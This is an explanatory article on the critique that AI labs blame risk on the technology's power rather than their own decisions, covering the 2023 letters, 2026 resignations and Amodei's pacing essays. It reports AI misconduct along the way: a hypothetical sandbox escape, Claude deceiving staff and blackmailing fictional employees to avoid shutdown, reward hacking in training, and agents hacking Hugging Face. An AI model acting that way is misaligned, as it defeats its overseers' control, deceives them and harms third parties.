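# The criticism that AI companies blame risk on the technology's power and not on their own conduct

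## What is the criticism, and who makes it?

AI labs, or frontier AI companies, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 their leaders have publicly warned of extreme risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Some researchers, journalists, politicians and former employees object to how the labs describe this risk. They argue that when a chief executive attributes the danger to the technology's power, listeners learn little about the executive's own decisions on how fast to build, how many people to put on safety, how much computing power to buy, what to test and when to release models.

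People make this complaint for quite different reasons, and it contains several claims that need different evidence.

### One invented event, told twice

Suppose an AI lab tests a new model overnight in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep the model off the internet. By morning, the model has got into another firm's computer system and copied files from it.

The lab might say that during a routine evaluation, the model found an unexpected way out of its environment and gained access to an outside system. It might add that the event shows how quickly such abilities are growing and how urgently society must prepare for them.

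An investigator might instead say that managers moved the test forward by two weeks to meet a launch date. Engineers gave the model a hacking exercise and assigned nobody to watch the logs. They left one network connection open so that the model could download software, and the model used that connection.

The lab's version is capability framing, which attributes risk to what an AI system can do. The investigator's is conduct framing, which attributes risk to what a company decides, spends, tests, releases or leaves undone.

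| | Capability framing | Conduct framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The model | Managers and engineers, then the model |
| Who could have prevented it? | Nobody in particular | The managers who set the date and the engineers who left the connection open |
| What remedy follows? | Research on model behaviour, public warnings, preparation by governments | A closed connection, staff on night duty, outside inspection, compensation for the other firm |

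Both versions can be accurate. A weaker model would have done nothing with the same open connection, so the model's ability is part of the cause. But if the connection had been closed and an engineer had been watching the logs, the stronger model would probably have failed too. Critics of capability framing therefore need to show that the labs' warnings leave out something readers need to judge who is responsible, but not that the warnings are false.

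Attributing risk to a company's conduct can mislead too. If a later model could get out of any sandbox a careful team knew how to build, a list of the team's lapses would omit the main problem, that nobody could have tested the model safely. But someone would still have bought the compute (the chips and data centres that supply computing power) and decided to train the model. Capability is therefore partly a result of conduct, and much of the dispute is about how far back through those decisions a warning should go.

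### Four claims inside one complaint

Critics tend to run four claims together:

1. The omission claim: capability framing leaves company decisions out.
2. The distraction claim: talk of extreme risk reduces the attention that people give to present harms and company conduct.
3. The gain claim: the labs use such talk for their own benefit, whether in publicity, investment or influence.
4. The weak-rules claim: such talk leads to laws that ask little of the labs.

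*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper that sorts the positions in public arguments about AI, shows how easily different criticisms merge by listing many of them under the heading that the existential risk narrative has corporate value. According to these criticisms, the narrative makes the technology look sophisticated, encourages investment, and distracts from other issues, particularly copyright and surveillance. It also lets companies appear to call for regulation while they escape it for "lesser" technologies that nobody expects to end the world. The paper adds that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests in this way without intending to. Similarly, evidence that labs benefit from their warnings does not establish the stronger claim that they warn because they benefit.

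Any of the four claims can be true while another is false. If a warning omits every decision a lab has made but still prompts reporters to ask about those decisions, the omission claim is true and the distraction claim is false. A warning from a sincere scientist with nothing to sell can crowd other subjects out of the news. A lab might gain from strict rules if its rivals would find them harder to meet. A legislature can also pass weak laws, or none, for reasons unrelated to how anyone describes AI.

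Replies to the criticism often address only one of its claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, sets out the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion, then disputes the premises. It argues that many people who worry about existential risk also worry about present risks, and that their arguments strengthen the case for oversight now. The paper also doubts that frightening people would be a clever corporate strategy, since tobacco and energy companies typically minimised the dangers of their products, and a company that plays up danger invites more regulation. This is a reasonable objection to the strong form of the gain claim, but it doesn't answer the omission claim. A lab could be sincere, and could bring regulation on itself, and still describe an accident without mentioning who left the connection open.

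These claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can test the omission claim by reading what the labs publish. Testing the distraction claim requires measuring attention, in news coverage or in surveys. Testing the gain claim requires tracing money and influence, and the weak-rules claim depends on the text of bills.

### The letters of 2023

The criticism took its present shape in an exchange in which the labs hardly took part. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

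A good deal of this letter is about the labs' conduct. The signatories described labs in an "out-of-control race", objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and asked for outside audits and for liability when AI causes harm. But what they feared was "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. The first source they cited for their opening sentence, about the risks of systems with "human-competitive intelligence", was a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which deals with the environmental impact and biases of large language models.

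Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, answered the letter on March 31 through the research institute DAIR. According to the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but objected to how it described the technology. They argued that language that inflates what AI can do leads people to trust its output too readily and "misattributes agency". In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted the same day, they concluded: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

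That sentence states the conduct framing as a principle. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the four authors' demand that people stop worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and focus on the "exploitative practices of the companies claiming to build them". They listed the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They described the AI race as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", a phrase also reported in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

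The omission and distraction claims had both been made within ten days of the letter. The gain claim had been made too, but its target was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaign group that wanted to halt the labs, rather than the labs themselves. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter set out a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. The institute answered that it did take present harms seriously and named several, including discrimination, the concentration of economic power and environmental damage. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the signatories had cited, took a position between the two sides. She thought AI could worsen dangers as large as nuclear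 war without reaching human-level intelligence.

Two months later, the heads of some of the labs signed a warning themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published on May 30, carried a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but no leader from Meta did.

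Unlike the March letter, the sentence doesn't mention labs, a race, audits or liability. It describes the risk as coming "from AI". Its comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war also draw attention away from the companies, since neither is a product that the signatories were selling. One sentence for so many people to sign could not include much, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke in the same release about immediate risks such as misinformation. But the sentence is capability framing in its barest form, and it leaves out the decisions of the executives who signed it. From then on, the criticism was aimed at the labs.

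After Altman testified in the US Senate in May 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, called it "such an irony" to hear concern about harm from people who were rapidly releasing the systems responsible. The AI Now Institute's *The Senate Is Getting a Crash Course on How to Regulate AI* includes her remark. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* publicised a letter in which digital-rights experts complained that the media was letting "narrow perceptions of risk" define the debate. They had in mind the attention given to Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just left Google to warn about the technology. In August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat in Scientific American's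 *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

### Warnings from inside, and September 2026

A different kind of critic then appeared among the labs' own staff. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had no doubts about extreme risk, but he wrote that at his company "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four such departures or mass statements before September 2026. The largest was an open letter in July 2026, in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it.

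On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him at length on both the technology's power and the companies' conduct. "Do not underestimate the power of this technology," Coxon wrote, and he predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything. He also wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it and raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to get there first. The Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), as Fortune ran it, put the accusation in the headline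 and the line about the technology's power in the summary.

The post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg points out that wide reach doesn't make a claim true or false, and Coxon gave few specifics in the part of his case about conduct. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he named no project to stop, no ignored warning and no leader who should go. The journalist Ian Krietzberg, whom she quotes, found nothing in the post about "specific company wrongdoing".

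That is right about lapses, but Coxon objected to the decision to race, which the labs made publicly and which can be proved without a leaked email. His accusation would have been quite useful to a legislator wondering whether private companies should be running this race at all, but not to a regulator hoping to correct a particular practice. Speaking out also cost Coxon money, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept his stake in OpenAI.

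The unusual response that week came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10% within a decade. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he added that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger presumably meant to be candid about a hard scientific problem, but the writer Cal Newport took his reply as an admission about what the company was doing, as the title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* shows.

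Politicians split along similar lines. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, spoke about the technology, calling the risk "scary as hell". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Murphy's reaction is a small piece of evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, because a warning about extinction led him directly to criticize the companies' conduct.

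On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Its central demand, which Isaac (2026) of The New York Times quoted in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, was to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models". Altman, Hassabis and Musk, whose company SpaceX now builds AI, agreed on social media. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it took nine hours for the four biggest labs to agree. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, according to Huo (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*. President Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel). Within days, the Associated Press pointed out that putting the agreement into practice would be harder than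 reaching it (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, ABC News, 2026).

The criticism that the labs were talking about the wrong thing appeared again on September 27, in a story by the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke about what the companies stood to gain. ABC News ran it as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). "Once again we're talking about existential risk," said Sarah Shoker, a fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. She said this came at the expense of dangers that exist today. Her main example was military AI, where "these systems are already used to kill people". She also named the environmental impact of data centres, AI-powered mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking incidents. She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable when the conversation moved away from these dangers.

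Shoker was making the distraction claim, along with the mild form of the gain claim. Military use fits the distraction claim well, because Amodei's call was about the pace of improvement, and slower improvement would do nothing about weapons already in service. The hacking incidents fit less well, because people who fear extreme risk had been talking about them all summer. The July letter followed the escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment. Coxon's post described the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, by OpenAI's agents as one of the "warning shots" that had made agreements between the labs more likely.

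Accounts of such cases can leave out the lab's part in the event, and news reports differ on this. Forlini wrote of OpenAI's agents "escaping their sandbox". Burke wrote that labs' agents had hacked outside websites "after being allowed to escape", which implies that the labs let it happen.

The labs answered Burke by citing their own conduct. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed to a recent pause in training its most advanced models, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

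### Three groups who want different things

The people quoted so far fall roughly into three groups. Some of them disagree strongly with each other, so a quotation from one group is poor support for another group's programme.

The Stochastic Parrots paper belongs with the criticism that focuses on present harm and corporate power. Critics in this group want transparency, liability, protection for workers, and public control over what companies build. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* urges campaigners to make AI "a fight about power, not progress". *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp of the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, gives the fullest statement of the reasoning. It starts by arguing that once people assume superintelligence is inevitable, they ask only how to make it safe, and not which AI systems society wants or who should be allowed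 to build them.

Müller and Spielkamp then argue that extreme risk is a convenient worry for a business, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. This argument works against warnings that require no sacrifice, but less well against a lab that gives up revenue now because of harm it fears later, so its force depends on what the labs do.

These critics disagree about extreme risk. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode calls the extinction claim "completely unsubstantiated" and sees it as cover for unethical companies and broken regulators. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but reject the priority that others give them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and grants that Amodei believes what he writes. He objects to the idea that the industry should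 police itself, and his case does not depend on the warnings being false. He argues that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires them, and that every proposal in Amodei's essay suits Anthropic.

Opponents of regulation use some of the same vocabulary for the opposite purpose. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, dismisses the calls to slow down as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump has called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Like Bode, they think the fear is inflated and suspect that somebody profits from it. But they have no use for the omission claim, because they are not asking for a closer look at company decisions. They also reverse the weak-rules claim, since they fear that the rules will be too strong, whereas Gebru, who also complains of hype, wants the state to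 step in.

Other critics believe the risk is extreme and say that the labs do not act on their own warnings. They include Leike, Coxon, the Future of Life Institute and the demonstrators who marched through San Francisco in July 2026 under the name "Stop the AI Race". Their most prominent ally in Congress is Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence. These critics accept nearly everything the labs say about capability and want the public to hear more of it, which puts them at odds with the distraction claim. Coxon thinks that preventing a global race may take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which would burden the labs far more than most of what the present-harms group proposes.

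Like the critics who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, this last group wants a say in whether to develop AI at all, whereas the chief executives offered in September 2026 to discuss how fast to develop it. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". In 2023 Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell had denied that AI development was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

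## How do AI companies describe the risks of their own products?

The omission claim is the easiest of the four to test because the labs publish a great deal about safety. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 published safety documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It found that the companies write at length about their responsibility for preventing harm but leave unclear who is accountable for harm that has already happened.

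### Seventy-five documents

De and colleagues chose the companies by the popularity of their chatbots. They ran the same Google search of each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust", "responsibility" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results. They excluded pages irrelevant to safety and anything written by outsiders. About half of the pages they kept are blog-style updates, and most of the rest are opinion pieces. They finished collecting pages in July 2025.

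Their method, critical discourse analysis, starts from the idea that language exercises power by making one view of the world seem normal. They looked at how each text presents the people and institutions in it, and at what the writer leaves out. Two of the researchers built a list of labels, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", and tried it on small random batches of texts. One of them then applied it to the whole set.

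The main finding depends on a distinction between responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm, and accountability, which is the obligation to explain and justify harm that a model has caused. People often use the two words interchangeably. The companies readily claim responsibility, and they also assign it to governments, civil society and users. Google, for instance, worries about users who "place more faith in its correctness than is warranted". The companies are much vaguer about accountability. In one passage Google promises to help shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" and lists the international bodies and laws it has contributed to, but does not say who would face consequences if something went wrong.

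Google comes closest to addressing its own responsibility when it discusses liability. It advises governments to be cautious, because the wrong rules "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". It wants no change to general liability law until thorough research has shown that existing law fails. This is a defensible legal position, but Google is itself a potential defendant in liability cases.

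Individual sentences follow a similar pattern. In the following examples, neither OpenAI nor Google traces a risk to a decision of its own. OpenAI attributes risk to the technology when it writes that "like any technology, these tools come with real risks", and then says that it works to build safety in. Google describes companies and developers as "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", which presents the company as a defender and other people as the danger. For the most serious technical risks, Google describes deceptive alignment, in which an AI system recognises that its aims conflict with human instructions and works around the safeguards.

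The labs do write about their own conduct, but mostly about how it prevents harm. Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, noticed the same imbalance in the debate that followed Coxon's resignation. People readily credit humans with preventing disasters, he wrote, but "rarely talk about human agency playing a role in bad outcomes". They predict that some ominous AI will kill everyone, but hardly ever that Anthropic will. If employees of his software company, Netlify, attacked a competitor's systems, even by accident, he would not expect to get away with blaming the cloud computing platform. Biilmann criticizes this omission without claiming that companies gain from it. He doesn't suspect a plot, and he thinks the people who issue the warnings are simply afraid.

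The evidence for that claim is limited to 75 documents, and the search terms probably skewed the sample. A search for "responsibility" and "trust" is likely to bring up statements of principle before incident reports. Because the method yields themes and quotations, it doesn't show what share of the documents fits the pattern. De and colleagues also did not compare the documents with those of airlines or drug makers, whose safety pages may read much the same. They expected to find power at work in the texts, and a more sympathetic reader might see ordinary corporate prose in some of the same sentences. Their study cannot establish why the companies write this way, how readers take it, or whether the companies keep their promises.

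### Amodei's five dangers

The researchers also left out texts by named individuals, which excluded the best-known warnings, the essays of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and described five kinds of danger it would pose.

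| Kind of risk | Where Amodei locates the danger | What he tells of Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting against human wishes | Unpredictable training, careless companies, a commercial race | Its model, Claude, used deception and blackmail in lab tests |
| Misuse for mass destruction | Disturbed individuals and terrorists with AI to help them | Its models may already help attackers, and it pays for filters |
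| Misuse for seizing power | The Chinese Communist Party, then democracies, other states and AI companies | It provides AI to defence and intelligence agencies in the US and allied democracies |
| Economic disruption | The speed and breadth of AI, extreme concentration of wealth | It publishes data on how people use its models, and its founders have pledged 80% of their wealth |
| Indirect effects | Very rapid scientific progress, ordinary business incentives | It trains Claude on a written set of principles |

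The claim that AI companies never name themselves as a danger is false, and the third row contains the strongest evidence against it. Amodei admits that the point is "somewhat awkward" for the head of such a company to make, but he names AI companies as the next tier of risk after states. He says they control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in theory brainwash. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate for such companies, and suggests that they publicly promise not to do things like stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

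But the danger in that passage is a company that sets out to seize power. Coxon and other critics from inside the labs have a more ordinary complaint, that companies build too fast because their rivals do. Amodei discusses this haste under the first heading, where he writes that the commercial race "will only continue to heat up" and will make it harder to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own. He doesn't say what Anthropic does to intensify the race. The only carelessness he describes there is at other companies. He writes that "some AI companies" have shown "a disturbing negligence towards the sexualization of children". Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* read this as a dig at Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

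Amodei is much more forthcoming about what Claude has done in tests. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived Anthropic's employees. In another, they told Claude it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who could shut it down. He adds that rival companies' models often did the same.

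A third experiment used real training environments with loopholes that let a model cheat. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, but it did so anyway and then began to behave destructively in other ways. In Amodei's account, it had "decided it must be a 'bad person'". Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, saying that this would help the company understand its environments better.

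An investigator would probably have started with the loopholes in the environments Anthropic used to train its models. Amodei mentions the loopholes but presents the episode as a lesson in the "strange and counterintuitive psychology" of AI models. He includes all the facts about the company's part, so his account differs from an investigator's in emphasis, and the omission claim doesn't really apply.

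The criticism applies better to Amodei's passage on biological weapons. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements suggested that AI models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The company therefore decided to release its new model, Claude Opus 4, with stronger protections. These include filters that account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. Amodei could have kept all of this private, but he does not discuss the option of holding the model back until the company understood the danger better. There may have been good reasons to release it, but he doesn't give them.

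Near the end, Amodei argues that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If he is right, no single company's decision to build changes much, and a warning loses little by leaving that decision out. Gebru and her co-authors had rejected this idea of a "preordained path" in 2023. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief that Anthropic's existence makes a difference. If a company can change how its rivals behave by setting a good example, it can presumably also make them move faster by moving fast itself.

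Amodei writes that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest safety measures struggle politically. He calls this "the trap": the prize is so great that "it is very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints" on AI. Quartz objected that he was describing "the very gold rush he's helping lead". He does attribute the failure to civilization, without mentioning the companies that stand to earn the money. The following month, he said on a podcast that he was uncomfortable with how much power had concentrated in the industry, and that it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". He attributed it partly to chance that a few particular people ended up leading these companies, Fortune (2026) reported. Chance may well explain why these people are in charge, but it doesn't explain why they keep training larger models.

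### The two essays on pacing

In January, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change, and both start from what AI can now do.

One risk is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build the next generation of AI systems. Amodei writes that this "is starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. The phrasing makes it sound like something happening to the companies. But he had written in January that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code, which requires managers to want it and engineers to set it up.

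His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He describes them as a swarm that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets nobody had asked it to. He warns readers not to dismiss the case as "the failure of one company", because similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, "including at Anthropic". He links to Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents.

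Amodei could easily have used the incident against his main rival, but he put his own company on the list instead, which counts in his favour. However, when a failure is attributed to the whole industry, nobody asks which manager approved which test. Amodei does at least draw a conclusion about conduct, since he wants every frontier lab to "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the incident).

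In the September essay, Amodei describes rivals and states as pressures on a careful company. He argues that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because it fears that rivals will, and that authoritarian powers may get the technology if the careful companies stay out. He writes that Anthropic has "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit."

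Karpf agreed with the remark about commercial incentives and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter post published the same day, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's planned stock market listing. Amodei could have explained the decisions behind both points. Leading the race might be necessary for Anthropic's influence, and a listing might pay for safety research, but readers need to hear those arguments to judge them.

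In November, Amodei (2026) went a good deal further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that developing AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his account, whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

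Here the head of a leading lab treats risk as a matter of conduct, which is close to the principle in *Stochastic Parrots* that accountability lies with the builders of AI. Some of the people who worry most about extreme risk disliked it for that reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to the claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement.

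Their objection matters for the omission claim because talking about its own choices can be more comfortable for a company than talking about the technology's power, though critics tend to assume it is always less so. If the danger depends on how carefully a lab works, and the lab says that it works carefully, the danger sounds manageable, whereas a warning about capability doesn't reassure anyone.

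### "Many mistakes"

A company can also talk about choices in general without accounting for its own. To be accountable in De and colleagues' sense, it would have to say what happened, who decided what, what else those people could have done and what it has changed since. Amodei's admission in November falls well short of this. He writes that Anthropic has surely "made many mistakes" in balancing safety against speed, but that its track record validates the strategy. He doesn't name a mistake there, and his next sentence is about the revenue and commercial lead Anthropic has given up for its mission.

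He had been more specific in a January footnote about the company's voluntary safety rules. Anthropic had found it "very easy to end up being too rigid" when applying them, because lines that seemed important in advance could look silly later. The error he identifies is therefore too much caution. That may be an honest report of what went wrong with those rules, but it is also the kind of fault a company can admit with the least harm to itself.

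His most valuable concession is in Part 2, where he explains Anthropic's strategy of what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practice leads rivals to match it. He writes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He therefore accepts that Anthropic's success adds to the speed he is warning about, and few executives volunteer that their company's main achievement makes the problem worse. He doesn't say how much it has added or which models did the most to speed up the others. He concludes that by operating in this way Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist, but nobody outside can check that, because it depends on a comparison with a world without Anthropic.

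Amodei's defenders could reply that an essay for the general public is the wrong place to look for an incident report. Anthropic publishes a "system card" with every model, often hundreds of pages long, describing the problems its testers found. It has published the investigation that he links to in September, and with Part 2 he announced specific steps, including a delay in training the next model. This is a good reply to the claim that the labs hide everything, so the omission claim is stronger against a lab's most prominent warnings than against its whole output. But a senator or a journalist is far more likely to read the essay than the system card, and will judge who is responsible based on the essay.

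Amodei's essays give few numbers about Anthropic's safety work. He writes in September that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying the risks, addressing them and informing the public. In the January essay, his only figure for the cost of a safeguard is the nearly 5% for filters. He does not say how many of Anthropic's people work on safety, or how much of its compute they get.

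### What other large companies disclose

Other large companies disclose far less. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies do not publicly acknowledge any risk from AI. They read documents from the 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 of the other 900, counting each of the random ones nine times to represent the rest. The margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged no risk.

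Saeri and colleagues searched 539 annual reports and other documents for 24 kinds of risk. They set a low bar, counting any statement in which a company recognised that a risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. A language model first sorted the passages, and people checked every result. The researchers found no relationship between the companies' statements and the judgement of 272 experts on which risks were the most severe. Two of the five risks that the experts rated worst are about conduct and power, and none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged either. These are the risk that companies or states race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, and the risk that power becomes concentrated among those who control AI.

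By comparison, Amodei's essays are unusually frank, since he discusses both. But the 62% figure can't show that the labs' own warnings are complete. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the researchers compiled it in December 2025. Most of the thousand companies use AI but don't build it, and a bank or an oil company that doesn't discuss AI is a poor standard for judging a lab that expects its products to endanger civilization. A company can also manage a risk without publishing anything about it.

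Thirteen of the top 100 companies in the study develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. These 13 acknowledged about eight risks each on average, compared with about three for the top 100 as a whole. Eleven acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk of AI systems acting against human goals.

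Thirteen companies are too few for fine comparisons, and a company may write differently in different places, as Google did when it discussed deceptive alignment in the documents that De and colleagues collected. Still, the criticism that companies blame risk on the technology's power fits the public warnings of a few chief executives better than it fits most of the big listed developers, which wrote about discrimination but not misalignment in the documents compared here.

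## Does talk of extreme risk draw attention away from company conduct?

The distraction claim is about cause and effect. When Sarah Shoker said in September 2026 that talk of existential risk came at the expense of dangers that exist today, she was comparing the world with one in which people talk less about extinction and pay more attention to something else. Nobody can observe that other world, so all the evidence is indirect. Another limit is that the best experiments tested members of the public, while critics mostly worry about legislators, journalists and funders.

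Talk of extreme risk could distract people from present harms, from company conduct, or from both, and the two only partly overlap. A newspaper can report a wrongful arrest after a faulty facial recognition match without asking who sold the software or how they had tested it. A story about labs racing to build superintelligence is about conduct, even if nobody has come to harm yet. Most researchers have measured attention to present harms, but people often quote their results as if they also covered company conduct.

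### The argument in premises

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors thought such talk spurred nations to race one another, which brought companies investment and weakened calls for regulation. They also thought it let a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion.

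*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and six co-authors, turns this and similar complaints into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- 1a. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- 1b. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- 1c. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
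- 1d. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in future.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The argument concludes that the talk does distract from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

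Their objection to 1a succeeds. Investment did rise, and funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extreme risk, so neither had to cause the other. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

Their objection to 1b is weaker. They point out that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives, but signing a statement is very different from shaping policy. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings and found that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Their stronger argument is that executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually while playing risks down, so executives' prominence in AI policy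 needs no special explanation.

Swoboda and colleagues cite two episodes from 2024 against 1c. Google's chief executive called the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from taking safety concerns to regulators. Neither is much evidence of how the companies usually talk. Dario Amodei's essays of 2026 are mostly about AI more powerful than today's, so the pattern exists among the best-known chief executives, even if large listed developers write more about discrimination than about misalignment.

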